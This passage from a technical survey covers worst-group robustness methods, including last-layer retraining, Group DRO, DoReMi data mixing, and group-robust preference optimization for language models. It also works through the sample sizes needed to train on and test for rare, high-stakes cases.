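Retraining one layer amounts to logistic regression, so it takes only minutes even for a large ImageNet network. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this retraining matches or beats the best previous methods on the standard benchmarks.

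Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out images gave much better results than reused training images, on which a fully trained network has almost no loss left. Nguyen (2022) applied the same idea in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, using one part of the training data to learn features and the other to train the final layer. This method has one setting to tune, the share of labelled data in each part. Nguyen reports that the method compares well with Group DRO and Just Train Twice.

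Last-layer retraining can only use features that reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important information in the later layers. They trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers and reported significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

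Retraining a network's last layer can also undo a correction. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a network on CelebA with Group DRO and got a worst-group accuracy of 86.3 percent, close to the 2019 and 2021 scores. When they froze the network and trained a new last layer on the original, unbalanced data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7 percent, about the same as ERM's 40.0. A separate classifier could still identify the person's sex from the frozen features 92.5 percent of the time.

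Deng and colleagues caution that this shows the features still let any classifier built on them use sex as a shortcut, not that the original Group DRO classifier relied on it. Someone who downloads a network trained with Group DRO and fits it to a new task on biased data may therefore get little of the original protection. When Deng and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the average features of men and women with the same hair colour closer together, the new last layer reached 64.1 percent, still well below the original score.

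### Choosing settings without group labels

Each of these methods has settings, such as the strength of the weight penalty and the number of epochs. Designers usually train many models and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training. If that set has group labels, they can choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Otherwise, they usually choose by average accuracy.

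Idrissi and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class sampling | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group sampling | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 |
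| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

ERM with group labels only on the validation set scored 73.5 percent, while Group DRO with group labels only on the training set scored 65.6 percent. Adding group labels to the validation set raised ERM by 15.6 points and Group DRO by 14.9, whereas switching from ERM to Group DRO added 7 points when the validation set had group labels. A designer who can label only a small share of the data should therefore label validation examples first.

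Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for methods meant to work without group labels in training. When they chose settings by average accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 percent on CelebA. Learning from Failure, which trains two models side by side, fell from 77.2 to 24.4 percent on CelebA. Choosing by average accuracy usually led to a weaker weight penalty and more epochs, and upweighting rare examples has little effect under those settings.

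The labelled validation set can be small if it contains enough rare cases. On CelebA, Just Train Twice scored as well with a validation set of 993 images as with one twenty times as large. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy held with 119 images but fell to 76.0 percent with about 60. Kirichenko and colleagues note that these methods all rely on validation sets with many examples from the rare groups. A random tenth of real data, set aside for validation, may contain only a handful of such examples.

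Recent methods rely more on the validation set. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network without group labels and saves several versions during training. It then fits a new last layer to each version using balanced, group-labelled validation data, and keeps the version with the highest validation worst-group accuracy. It selects a version only after refitting because a network that does badly with its original last layer can do well with a new one. The paper reports an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0 percent, compared with 83.9 percent for the best earlier method that used the same labels. The earlier scores come from other papers with different training procedures, so the true difference may be larger or smaller.

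The reweighting method of Jo and colleagues, also from 2026, needs only one round of ERM training, but it relies on a clean reference set drawn from validation examples with group labels. Jo and colleagues report the best worst-group accuracy to date on the standard benchmarks. Both methods need group labels for the validation set instead of the training set, which makes labelling much cheaper, but someone still has to know the groups.

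### Wider comparisons and scarce data

Researchers usually test a new method against a few other methods they chose themselves, which favours the new method. Independent benchmarks run many methods under the same conditions. Examples are WILDS and Yang and colleagues' 2023 benchmark of subpopulation shift, in which groups become more or less common between training and use. Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, who review such comparisons in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), write that the results are often mixed and that ERM sometimes matches or beats the best corrective methods. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' finding that better tuning made ERM much more competitive.

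Delzer and Bender ran their own comparison on much smaller datasets, because hospitals and other high-stakes users often have little data. They used five image tasks:

- telling dark squares from bright ones, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut
- telling smiling faces from others, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut
- telling blond people from others, with sex as the shortcut
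- finding cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images have different colours
- judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut

The first four tasks each had two versions, which together with the follicle data made nine datasets. Each of the eight versions had 800 training images, with only 8 in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each rare group. The follicle data had more rare cases, with at least 93 training images per group.

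They trained a network on each dataset by ERM and then tried to correct it with five methods: group DRO, last-layer retraining, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it. RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalizes the network's sensitivity to it. CFKD adds edited images to the training data, as in the earlier work by Bender and colleagues. The table shows scores averaged over the nine datasets, for runs with correct group labels.

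| Method | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, uncorrected | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Group DRO usually did better than last-layer retraining but gained less than RR-ClArC and CFKD. Group DRO and last-layer retraining were also at a disadvantage they wouldn't have in normal use. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to start from the same network and data, so they had no held-out images for last-layer retraining. It had to use 32 of the training images, and on most datasets the network already classified all of these correctly. They also applied Group DRO to the trained network, which often had almost no training loss left to reduce, instead of using it from the start of training.

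CFKD had an advantage because it drew on information about rare cases that the other methods lacked. A second network judged the edited images in place of a human expert, and Delzer and Bender had trained that network on a balanced version of the data. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The gap between methods was smaller on the follicle images, which had more rare cases. Mean accuracy across groups was 72.5 percent for ERM, 79.2 for Group DRO, 82.7 for last-layer retraining and 83.9 for CFKD. On one version of the cancer images, CFKD and RR-ClArC brought no improvement, while Group DRO and last-layer retraining gained about 6 points.

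The blond hair task shows how much Group DRO depends on the number of rare cases. On the full CelebA training set, which has 1,387 blond men, Sagawa and colleagues used it to more than double ERM's worst-group accuracy. In the version with only 8 blond men, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 40.6 to 43.0 percent. That version also used a smaller network that was not pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain some of the difference, but 8 men can't represent the variety of blond men in new photographs.

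With two validation images in a rare group, validation accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A model whose true accuracy on the group is 50 percent has a one in four chance of classifying both images correctly. In one version of the smiling-face task, Group DRO with correct group labels had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8 percent, lower than the uncorrected network's 7.3 percent. Group DRO reached 40.8 percent with labels from an automatic tool that groups images by what the network focuses on, even though only a fifth of the images the tool put in one rare group belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to the tiny validation sets.

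The automatic tool also produced no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On the blond hair task, it often sorted the portraits by background colour instead of by sex. It worked reliably only on the artificial squares, so designers can't yet use it in place of people who know the groups.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

All the scores above are accuracies, which depend only on whether the model's top answer was right, not on the probability the model gave it. Suppose two classifiers each get 90 of 100 cases right in their worst group, giving the correct answer a probability of 95 percent each time. On the other ten cases, one gives the correct answer a probability of 40 percent and the other 0.01 percent. Both have a worst-group accuracy of 90 percent, but their average log losses on the group are 0.14 and 0.97 nats.

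Accuracy is even less informative about events that are unlikely but serious. Suppose two triage classifiers see the same large set of patients, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of being urgent. The first classifier gives every patient a 10 percent probability of being urgent, and the second gives every patient 0.1 percent. Both label every patient "not urgent", so both have an accuracy of zero on the urgent patients and 100 percent on the others. Their worst-group accuracy is therefore the same, although the second classifier understates the risk by a factor of 100. The expected log loss is 0.325 nats for the first classifier and 0.69 for the second.

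A model is calibrated if events it gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Methods that balance the groups tend to make calibration worse because, like the outcome weights discussed earlier, they inflate the predicted odds of the rarer answer. On CelebA, group sampling would multiply the predicted odds that a man is blond by about 48, since the training set has about 48 men without blond hair for every blond man.

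Delzer and Bender could see changes in confidence directly by plotting the model's output for every combination of square and background brightness. Group DRO classified more of the rare cases correctly, but its confidence on the common cases fell, and in one version its accuracy on them fell too. P-ClArC also corrected many rare cases, without this loss.

The groups in most of these benchmarks are unsuitable for checking calibration, which requires groups defined by the input alone, such as all birds photographed on land. Every image in a group such as "waterbirds on land" has the same correct label, so even a perfectly calibrated model would look underconfident there if some of the images were unclear.

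## Results in training language models

Language models, which predict the next word of a text, rarely fit every training example, unlike the classifiers in the previous section. Large ones are usually trained on only about one pass through their data, so their log loss stays well above zero and weights on training examples can keep their effect. Results from language models are therefore the best available evidence on how worst-case training would affect a probabilistic world model.

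### Training for an unknown mix of topics

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that extra training text can worsen a model's predictions. They scored models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per word, so lower is better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews (3.47 nats per word). When newswire sentences made up 90 percent of the training text, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43 (3.76 nats per word).

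Some of this harm is unavoidable when a model must predict a sentence without knowing its source. A perfect model of the mixture gives reviews only 10 percent of its probability, so its loss on a review can be up to log 10, or 2.3 nats, higher than that of a perfect model of reviews alone. With equal weight on the two sources, the extra loss is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Over a 15-word sentence, these limits are about 0.15 and 0.05 nats per word.

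Oren and colleagues wanted one model that would do well on whatever mix of topics it was used for. They sorted the training sentences into ten topics with a standard clustering method and applied CVaR to the topics, which capped each topic's weight at 1/α times its share of the training data. With ten equally common topics and α = 0.2, the two worst topics would each get half of the weight. In practice, every topic kept at least a tenth of its ordinary weight, which made training more stable.

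They used topics because an opponent who can choose individual sentences will choose garbled ones. When they applied CVaR to individual sentences instead, perplexity on reviews rose above 80.

### Why the loss needs a baseline

Grouping the data by topic was not enough, because news is harder to predict than reviews and an objective based on raw loss puts the most weight on the noisiest group, as in the earlier examples. When Oren and colleagues trained on raw log loss, the model concentrated almost entirely on the newswire and did badly on reviews.

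To fix this, they subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss possible on that topic, as minimax regret does. They estimated it by fitting a separate bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, to each topic. A bigram model is far from the best possible predictor, but the method only has to rank the topics correctly, and the ranking stays the same if the bigram model's loss is too high by the same amount on every topic.

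In the main experiment, Oren and colleagues trained language models on 500,000 review sentences mixed with increasing amounts of newswire. A little newswire helped the ordinary model, but once reviews made up less than about 40 percent of the text, its perplexity on reviews rose sharply. With 10 percent reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity by 5.5 points, half of the increase caused by the newswire. It did nearly as well as a version that was given the source of each sentence. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, a source not in the training data.

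The ordinary model, however, still did better on common newswire sentences. Topic CVaR with α = 0.2 also raised perplexity by about 2 points when the training text was all reviews and there was nothing to protect against. Oren and colleagues never set α below 0.2, even when reviews made up only a tenth of the data, because smaller values could make the gradients unstable.

### DoReMi and the choice of training data

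A language model's training text comes from many domains, such as Wikipedia, computer code and web pages, and developers must decide how much of each to include. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses Group DRO to set these proportions in three steps.

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO. Each domain's loss is the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's, with negative differences counted as zero for each word or word fragment. Record the domain weights throughout training and average them.
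3. Discard both small models. Draw a new dataset in which each domain's share equals its average weight, and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. They used small models with 280 million parameters to set the mixture for a model with 8 billion. The table shows the large model's loss, in nats, on new text from six of the domains.

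| Domain | Default share | DoReMi share | Loss, default mixture | Loss, DoReMi mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 11.2% | 60.6% | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| ArXiv papers | 10.5% | 0.4% | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| PubMed Central papers | 10.7% | 0.5% | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| Enron emails | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.62 | 1.44 |

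DoReMi lowered the loss on all 22 domains, including those whose share of the training data it had cut by a factor of 20 or more. On five language tasks, with one worked example in each prompt, average accuracy rose from 20.0 to 26.6 percent. The model reached the final accuracy of the default mixture after 75,000 of its 200,000 training steps. Training the two small models added 8 percent to the computation.

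Xie and colleagues suggest why every domain could improve at once. Very predictable text takes few examples to learn, and so does very unpredictable text, because a new model starts out with nearly uniform predictions that are already close to right. Shifting training data from these domains to those in between would then do little harm, and what the model learns there may help it everywhere. They illustrate the difference in how many examples are needed with three toy sources, one that always gives the same token, one that gives three tokens with equal probability, and one in between.

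This was a general improvement more than a correction of concentrated errors. The worst domain's loss fell by 0.25 nats, from 1.71 to 1.46, while the average fell by 0.24, from 1.64 to 1.40. Under the default mixture, the worst domain's loss had been only 0.07 nats above the average, so no domain was served especially badly.

The reference model was essential here too. When Xie and colleagues ran the method on the proxy's raw loss, which gives more weight to the hardest domains, the worst domain's loss for a model with 280 million parameters was 2.66 nats, higher than the 2.39 with the default mixture. With the full method it was 2.19.

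### The model trained with Group DRO itself

DoReMi uses Group DRO to train only the proxy model, which it then discards. Xie and colleagues compared the proxy with ordinary models of the same size, trained on either the default mixture or the DoReMi mixture.

| Parameters | Worst domain's loss, default mixture | Worst domain's loss, DoReMi mixture | Worst domain's loss, Group DRO proxy | Domains where the proxy beat the default |
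|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.19 | 2.33 | 19 of 22 |
| 510 million | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.23 | 0 of 22 |
| 760 million | 2.05 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 0 of 22 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.11 | 0 of 22 |

At 510 million parameters and above, models trained with Group DRO did worse than ordinarily trained models on all 22 domains. Group DRO minimized the worst excess loss, which can rank models differently from the worst raw loss, but a model with higher loss on every domain is worse by both measures.

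Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is that the proxy multiplies each domain's loss by its weight, whereas the final model trains on text sampled from each domain in proportion to its weight. Both methods have the same average effect on the model, but the noise differs. The weights also depended on the size of the proxy. With 280 million parameters, the proxy put 61 percent of the weight on one collection of web text, and with 1 billion it put 33 percent on a different one. The 8 billion parameter model had a worst-domain loss of 1.58 nats with the larger proxy's weights, compared with 1.46 with the smaller proxy's.

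### Later methods and the return to averages

Later work has mostly continued to choose the data mixture with small models but stopped optimizing for the worst case. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures, fitted a regression to predict loss from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on web text. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, proposed ByDoRe, which learns a probability distribution over mixtures.

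Both teams trained 1-billion-parameter models on the 17 domains of The Pile that are still available. The table shows average scores, in percent, on question-answering and other language tasks. The tasks and amount of training differ between the two columns, so scores can be fairly compared only within a column.

| Training mixture | 2024 comparison, 14 tasks | 2026 comparison, 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|
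| Default | 45.1 | 45.75 |
| Web text only | 46.8 | 47.83 |
| DoReMi | 46.8 | 47.94 |
| RegMix | 47.3 | 48.22 |
| ByDoRe | not tested | 48.50 |

DoReMi beat the default mixture in both comparisons, but it only matched a mixture that used just one of the 17 domains. Much of its gain on these tasks may therefore come from using more web text. The 2024 comparison could understate DoReMi's performance, since Liu and colleagues rescaled its published weights from 22 domains to 17. Neither comparison measures performance on the worst domain, which DoReMi was designed to protect.

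RegMix did worse when the domains were unusual. In a second test by Yuan and colleagues, built around computer code and the Enron emails, RegMix averaged 33.15 percent, compared with 37.72 for a mixture chosen by hand, 38.18 for DoReMi and 38.35 for ByDoRe. RegMix assumes that the best mixture for a tiny model is also best for a large one, which did not hold for the emails.

Yuan and colleagues also found that DoReMi's weights swing widely during training. The model reads each text only once, so a domain's measured loss is noisy, and the average weights take a long time to settle. *Chameleon* (2025), another method for choosing mixtures, reports that DoReMi's weights are either sensitive to the length of training or slow to converge. In tests of their own method, Yuan and colleagues got a much lower loss by changing how much text they drew from each domain than by multiplying each domain's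 loss by a weight. This result supports Xie and colleagues' explanation for their poor proxies.

Weights can also collapse onto a single domain. *ProMix* (2026) applies a similar method to robot training data, with a reference model and a regularizer that restrains the weights. Without the regularizer, the weights collapsed within about 25,000 steps. Without the reference model, they kept concentrating on one domain, and the others got too little training.

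*GRAPE* by Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025) applies Group DRO to the tasks a model should be good at instead of the domains it learns from. At each update, it measures how much the loss on each task just fell, as a fraction of its current value. It then gives more weight to the tasks that are improving most slowly and draws more text from the domains that help with them. A model with 700 million parameters averaged 49.6 percent accuracy on six reasoning tasks when trained with GRAPE, compared with 48.1 percent with equal shares of every domain and 48.7 percent with DoGE, an earlier method that weights the tasks equally. The lowest score on any task was 28.6 percent with GRAPE, 28.1 percent with equal shares and 26.0 percent with DoGE.

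Measuring improvement removes the need for a reference model, but it makes noisy groups a problem again for a different reason. Once the model has learned all it can from a task, it stops improving on that task, so the rule gives the task more weight. Fan and colleagues report that the larger of their two models concentrated on one difficult task late in training, while the smaller one, with 125 million parameters, spread the weight over several. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to conflicts between tasks.

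*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the data-mixing method that the Allen Institute for AI developed for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The method trains many small models on fixed mixtures, uses regression to predict performance, and minimizes the average loss over 52 tasks. Chen, Murray and colleagues accept that DoReMi has worked in some settings, but they cite an earlier analysis that found faults in how DoReMi updates the weights, and they note that people generally consider regression simpler to implement. In their test with 64 domains and a model of 1 billion parameters, the method improved performance by about 12 percent over using each domain in proportion to its size.

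This objective averages over tasks without giving the worst one extra weight, so it can favour a mixture that greatly improves 51 tasks but makes one much worse. Chen and colleagues also limit how often training may repeat the text of a small domain, since too much repetition makes the model worse. This limits how much extra weight a rare domain can get, whatever the objective.

### Preferences that differ between groups of people

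Developers usually train a language model further on people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

−log σ(β × [log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]),

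where π is the probability the model gives an answer, π_ref is the probability before this training, β is a constant and σ turns any number into a probability. This is a log loss on the question of which answer the person preferred, so the worst-case objectives above apply to it directly.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) treats separate sets of comparisons, such as those from different populations, as groups. Its objective is

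(1 − χ) × (weighted average of the group losses) + χ × (largest group loss),

where χ runs from 0 to 1. A setting of 0 gives ordinary DPO with chosen group weights, and 1 gives Group DRO.

Suppose 90 percent of the comparisons come from people who prefer the longer answer nine times out of ten, and 10 percent from people who prefer the shorter one just as often. If the prompt doesn't show which group the user belongs to, the model must give everyone the same probability of preferring the longer answer.

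| χ | Probability of preferring the longer answer | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| 0.44 or more | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Once χ reaches about 0.44, the two losses are equal and raising it further changes nothing. The model then favors long and short answers equally, which matches neither group's preference. Identifying which kind of user is asking would help both groups more than any choice of χ.

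This objective also uses raw losses, so training may give most of its weight to a group whose members disagree with one another and have no clear preference to learn.

MaxMin-RLHF (2024), as outlined in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), infers the groups from the comparisons. It learns a separate reward function for each group by expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and refitting the functions. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest reward that any group gets. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward in one group's function would fit that group's data equally well. Which group counts as worst off therefore depends on how the designer puts the functions on a common scale.

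Other versions of DPO protect against changes that have nothing to do with named groups of people.

- *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) covers changes in the prompts. The opponent may move a fraction ρ of the probability from some prompts to others. The worst move takes it from the prompts with the lowest loss and puts it all on the one with the highest, so a single mislabelled comparison could take up the whole allowance.
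- *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers errors in the preferences themselves. Its argument is that developers control how they collect prompts and answers, but people's judgements stay noisy however many comparisons they make.
- *TPO* (2026) combines changes in preferences, prompts and group weights. Its version for preferences adds a penalty that keeps the gap between the preferred and rejected answers from growing without limit. Since growing margins are what make weights fade in classifiers, the penalty might also help the group weights keep their effect.

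### What carries over to rare, high-stakes queries

Two results from these experiments should apply to any large predictor trained by log loss. First, changing the training data mixture affects performance even at 8 billion parameters, so the effect of weighting doesn't disappear as it does in a classifier that fits every example. Second, worst-case training on log loss needs a baseline, since removing it made results worse in the experiments of Oren and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and *ProMix*.

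The choice of baseline matters more for rare queries. DoReMi compares the proxy with a reference model of the same size that has had ordinary training. If both models learn the same mistake on a rare kind of case, the difference in their losses is about zero and the weight on that case never rises. The method can therefore find domains that the proxy is learning slowly, but not errors that the two models share. A separate reference for each group, like the bigram models, would avoid this, but it needs enough examples of the group to train on.

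The groups in these experiments were also much more common than the queries a guardrail depends on. Eight of the 22 Pile domains each made up less than 1 percent of the text, but even the smallest, philosophy papers, had 0.27 percent. That is 2,700 times the share of a one-in-a-million kind of query. The training run for DoReMi's large model used about 102 million passages, so a one-in-a-million kind of text would appear in about 100 of them. If Group DRO treated these as a twenty-third domain and drew from all domains equally, it would show the model each passage about 43,000 times. The model would almost certainly memorize them, like the heart attack notes in the triage example.

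Topic CVaR was unstable below α = 0.2, so it could raise the weight on any topic to at most five times its ordinary value. A group that makes up one millionth of the data would need its weight multiplied by 200,000 to receive a fifth of the total.

Part of topic CVaR's benefit also does not carry over to a question-answering model. Oren and colleagues' model had to predict sentences without information about their source, so the weights determined which source it fit best. A question-answering model can usually identify the kind of query it receives, so the weights mainly affect how fast it learns each kind, which is closer to the effect reported in DoReMi.

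All of these models learned to predict what people write or prefer. Suppose one domain is a forum whose members believe in a useless remedy. Lowering the model's loss on that domain makes it better at predicting posts that praise the remedy, but the Predictor in the Scientist AI proposal has to give the probability that the remedy works. Preference data have the same limit, because people may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one. A model could have a low loss on every domain and rater group and still give the wrong probability of harm.

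## How much data rare cases need for training and testing

Giving a rare group more weight makes its errors count more, but it adds no new examples. If the training data contain 100 cases from the group, the model's measured loss on the group comes from those 100 cases, whether they get 1 percent of the weight or 90 percent. Heavy weights also make the overall weighted loss noisier.

### Effective sample size

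The effective sample size expresses this noise as a number of equally weighted examples. Suppose n independent losses each have a variance of σ². Their weighted average has a variance of σ² × (w₁² + … + wₙ²) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)², and a plain average of m losses has a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

and this m is the effective sample size. It equals n if all the weights are the same and is smaller otherwise.

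A group that makes up one in 10,000 of a million training examples has 100 examples. If the weights add up to 1 and the group gets half of the total, each of its examples has a weight of 0.005 and each of the others has about 0.0000005. The squared weights add up to about 0.0025, nearly all from the rare group. The effective sample size is 1 divided by this sum, or about 400. The last column of the table assumes that individual losses have a standard deviation of 1 nat.

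| Rare group's share of the weight | Weight on each rare example (common = 1) | Effective sample size | Standard error of the weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (unweighted) | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 nats |
| 1% | 101 | 505,000 | 0.0014 nats |
| 10% | 1,111 | 9,920 | 0.01 nats |
| 50% | 9,999 | 400 | 0.05 nats |

Multiplying the group's weight by a hundred still leaves an effective sample of half a million. At larger weights, the effective sample size is roughly 100 divided by the square of the group's share. Shimodaira's milder weights, raised to the power 0.5, would reduce the ratio from 9,999 to about 100, as in the second row. Getting both a large share and a large effective sample requires more rare cases. With 1,000 rare examples instead of 100, the effective sample in the last row would be about 4,000.

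### Learning several groups at once

Learning theorists call the worst-group problem multi-distribution learning. They ask how many examples a learner needs to bring its loss on the worst of k groups within ε of the lowest worst-group loss that any model in a given class can reach. The answer depends on how rich the class is, which is often measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. Learning a single group takes on the order of d/ε² examples.

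A learner that draws equally from every group may need k times as many. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, proved that a learner can do much better by deciding as it goes along which group to draw from next. For a class with a finite number of models, |H|, the total is on the order of

(log |H| + k × log(k/δ)) / ε²,

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The groups add to the cost of learning one distribution instead of multiplying it. For classes with a VC dimension of d, a gap remained between the best algorithm and the proven minimum until December 2023, when two papers nearly closed it. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reached (d + k)/ε² up to logarithmic factors, and Peng got almost the same result in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023).

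Suppose d is 1,000, there are 100 groups and ε is 0.05. Ignoring constants and logarithms, one group would need 400,000 examples, sampling all 100 groups equally would take 40 million, and sampling on demand would take 440,000.

The saving comes from how the algorithm uses each example. In the game between the learner and its opponent, one example from the current mix of groups gives an estimate of every candidate model's loss on that mix, so the learner needs few examples to update its choice. The opponent's update requires k examples to estimate the loss on every group, but the algorithm can reuse them after the model and the mix have changed.

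All of this assumes that the learner can get examples from any group on demand. If examples arrive at their natural frequency, measuring the loss to within about 0.05 on a group that makes up one in 10,000 takes around 400 examples from that group, and hence 4 million random draws, nine times the on-demand total for all 100 groups. In the triage example, heart attacks without chest pain are 0.2 percent of visits, so the hospitals would have to wait for 200,000 more visits to double their 400 cases, unless other hospitals shared their past records.

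Even a designer who can order examples usually orders them in batches. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs close to the minimum number of examples and collects them in roughly √k rounds for k groups, which would be about ten rounds for 100 groups. If some model in the class makes no errors, a few rounds bring most of the benefit.

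The algorithm that achieves the guarantee for VC classes returns a set of models with probabilities and picks one at random for each case. Zhang and colleagues prove that returning a single fixed model from the class can require on the order of dk/ε² examples, which is again 40 million in the example. Convex losses avoid this problem because a learner can average the models it has visited, and the average is itself a model in the class. Less is known about neural networks. The result of Cao and colleagues for a single neuron takes the same number of examples from each group and about kd/ε² in total, where d is now the number of inputs.

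### Group DRO under log loss

The bounds above also assume that the loss can't exceed a fixed limit, usually 1, so they don't apply directly to the log loss. A designer can impose a limit by setting a floor on the probability the model gives any outcome. With a floor of 0.001, the loss is at most 6.9 nats. Rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 shrinks the tolerance by a factor of 6.9, which multiplies the number of examples needed by 6.9², or about 48. With a floor of one in a million, the multiplier is about 190. These are worst-case figures, and a model that rarely comes near the floor should need far fewer examples.

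Guo and colleagues analyze the log loss without this device, for classifiers that compute each class's score as a weighted sum of the inputs. They prove that the fitted coefficients approach the ideal ones quickly as data accumulate. But the usual margin of error for each coefficient can fail, because the estimates need not follow a bell curve even in large samples. This can happen when very similar sources make the weights unstable, or when one source is so much harder than the rest that it gets all the weight. In the second case, the weight can't exceed 1, so any error in estimating it is an underestimate. They instead perturb the estimation problem many times and build an interval from the results. The interval's width still shrinks at the usual rate, roughly halving with four times the data. These results are not guaranteed to hold for a large network, but the problem with margins of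 error probably occurs there too.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a test of n independent cases finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of such a result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on r is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × log(1 − r) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small r, log(1 − r) is close to −r, which gives r ≈ 3/n. A test therefore needs about 3 million cases with no failures to show a failure rate below one in a million. If the claim is about a group, the cases must come from that group.

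| Claim about the group's failure rate | Cases needed from the group | Random cases needed if the group is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 3 million |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 million |
| Below one in a million | 3 million | 30 billion |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the designer would then need 4.7 million cases to make the same claim. This makes the test hard to pass. A model whose true failure rate is half the permitted rate of one in a million has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3 million cases without a failure. If its true rate is one in 10 million, the chance is 74 percent.

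The rule of three holds only if the test cases resemble the ones in use, which may not be true when adversaries choose the requests. Checkers must also recognize every failure. If they miss a third of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 4.5/n, and for queries with no observed answer they may have nothing to check against.

A designer with only an ordinary test set might try weighting its cases instead. Kimura and Hino describe importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies each held-out loss by its importance weight and gives an almost unbiased estimate of the loss in use. But a test set of 1,000 cases has a 90 percent chance of containing no member of a one-in-10,000 group. The weighted estimate then leaves the group out and can be too low, even though it is almost right on average. In most of the other test sets, the estimate depends on a single case with a very large weight.

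### The worst of many noisy scores

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10 percent on each of 100 groups, and a designer tests it on 100 cases from each. By chance, the highest of the 100 measured rates will be about 18 percent on average. With 25 cases per group, it will be about 27 percent. The designer would report a badly served group where none exists. The measured worst-group error is too high on average because the group with the highest measured rate is selected partly for bad luck. The smallest groups tend to have the highest measured error because their measurements are the noisiest. This noise is inversely proportional to the square root of group size, as is the group adjustment used in training.

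The simplest correction is to use half of the cases to find the worst group and the other half to score it. In the example, this gives 10 percent on average. It measures the chosen group's error without bias, but that group may not be the true worst one, so the result somewhat underestimates the worst-group error.

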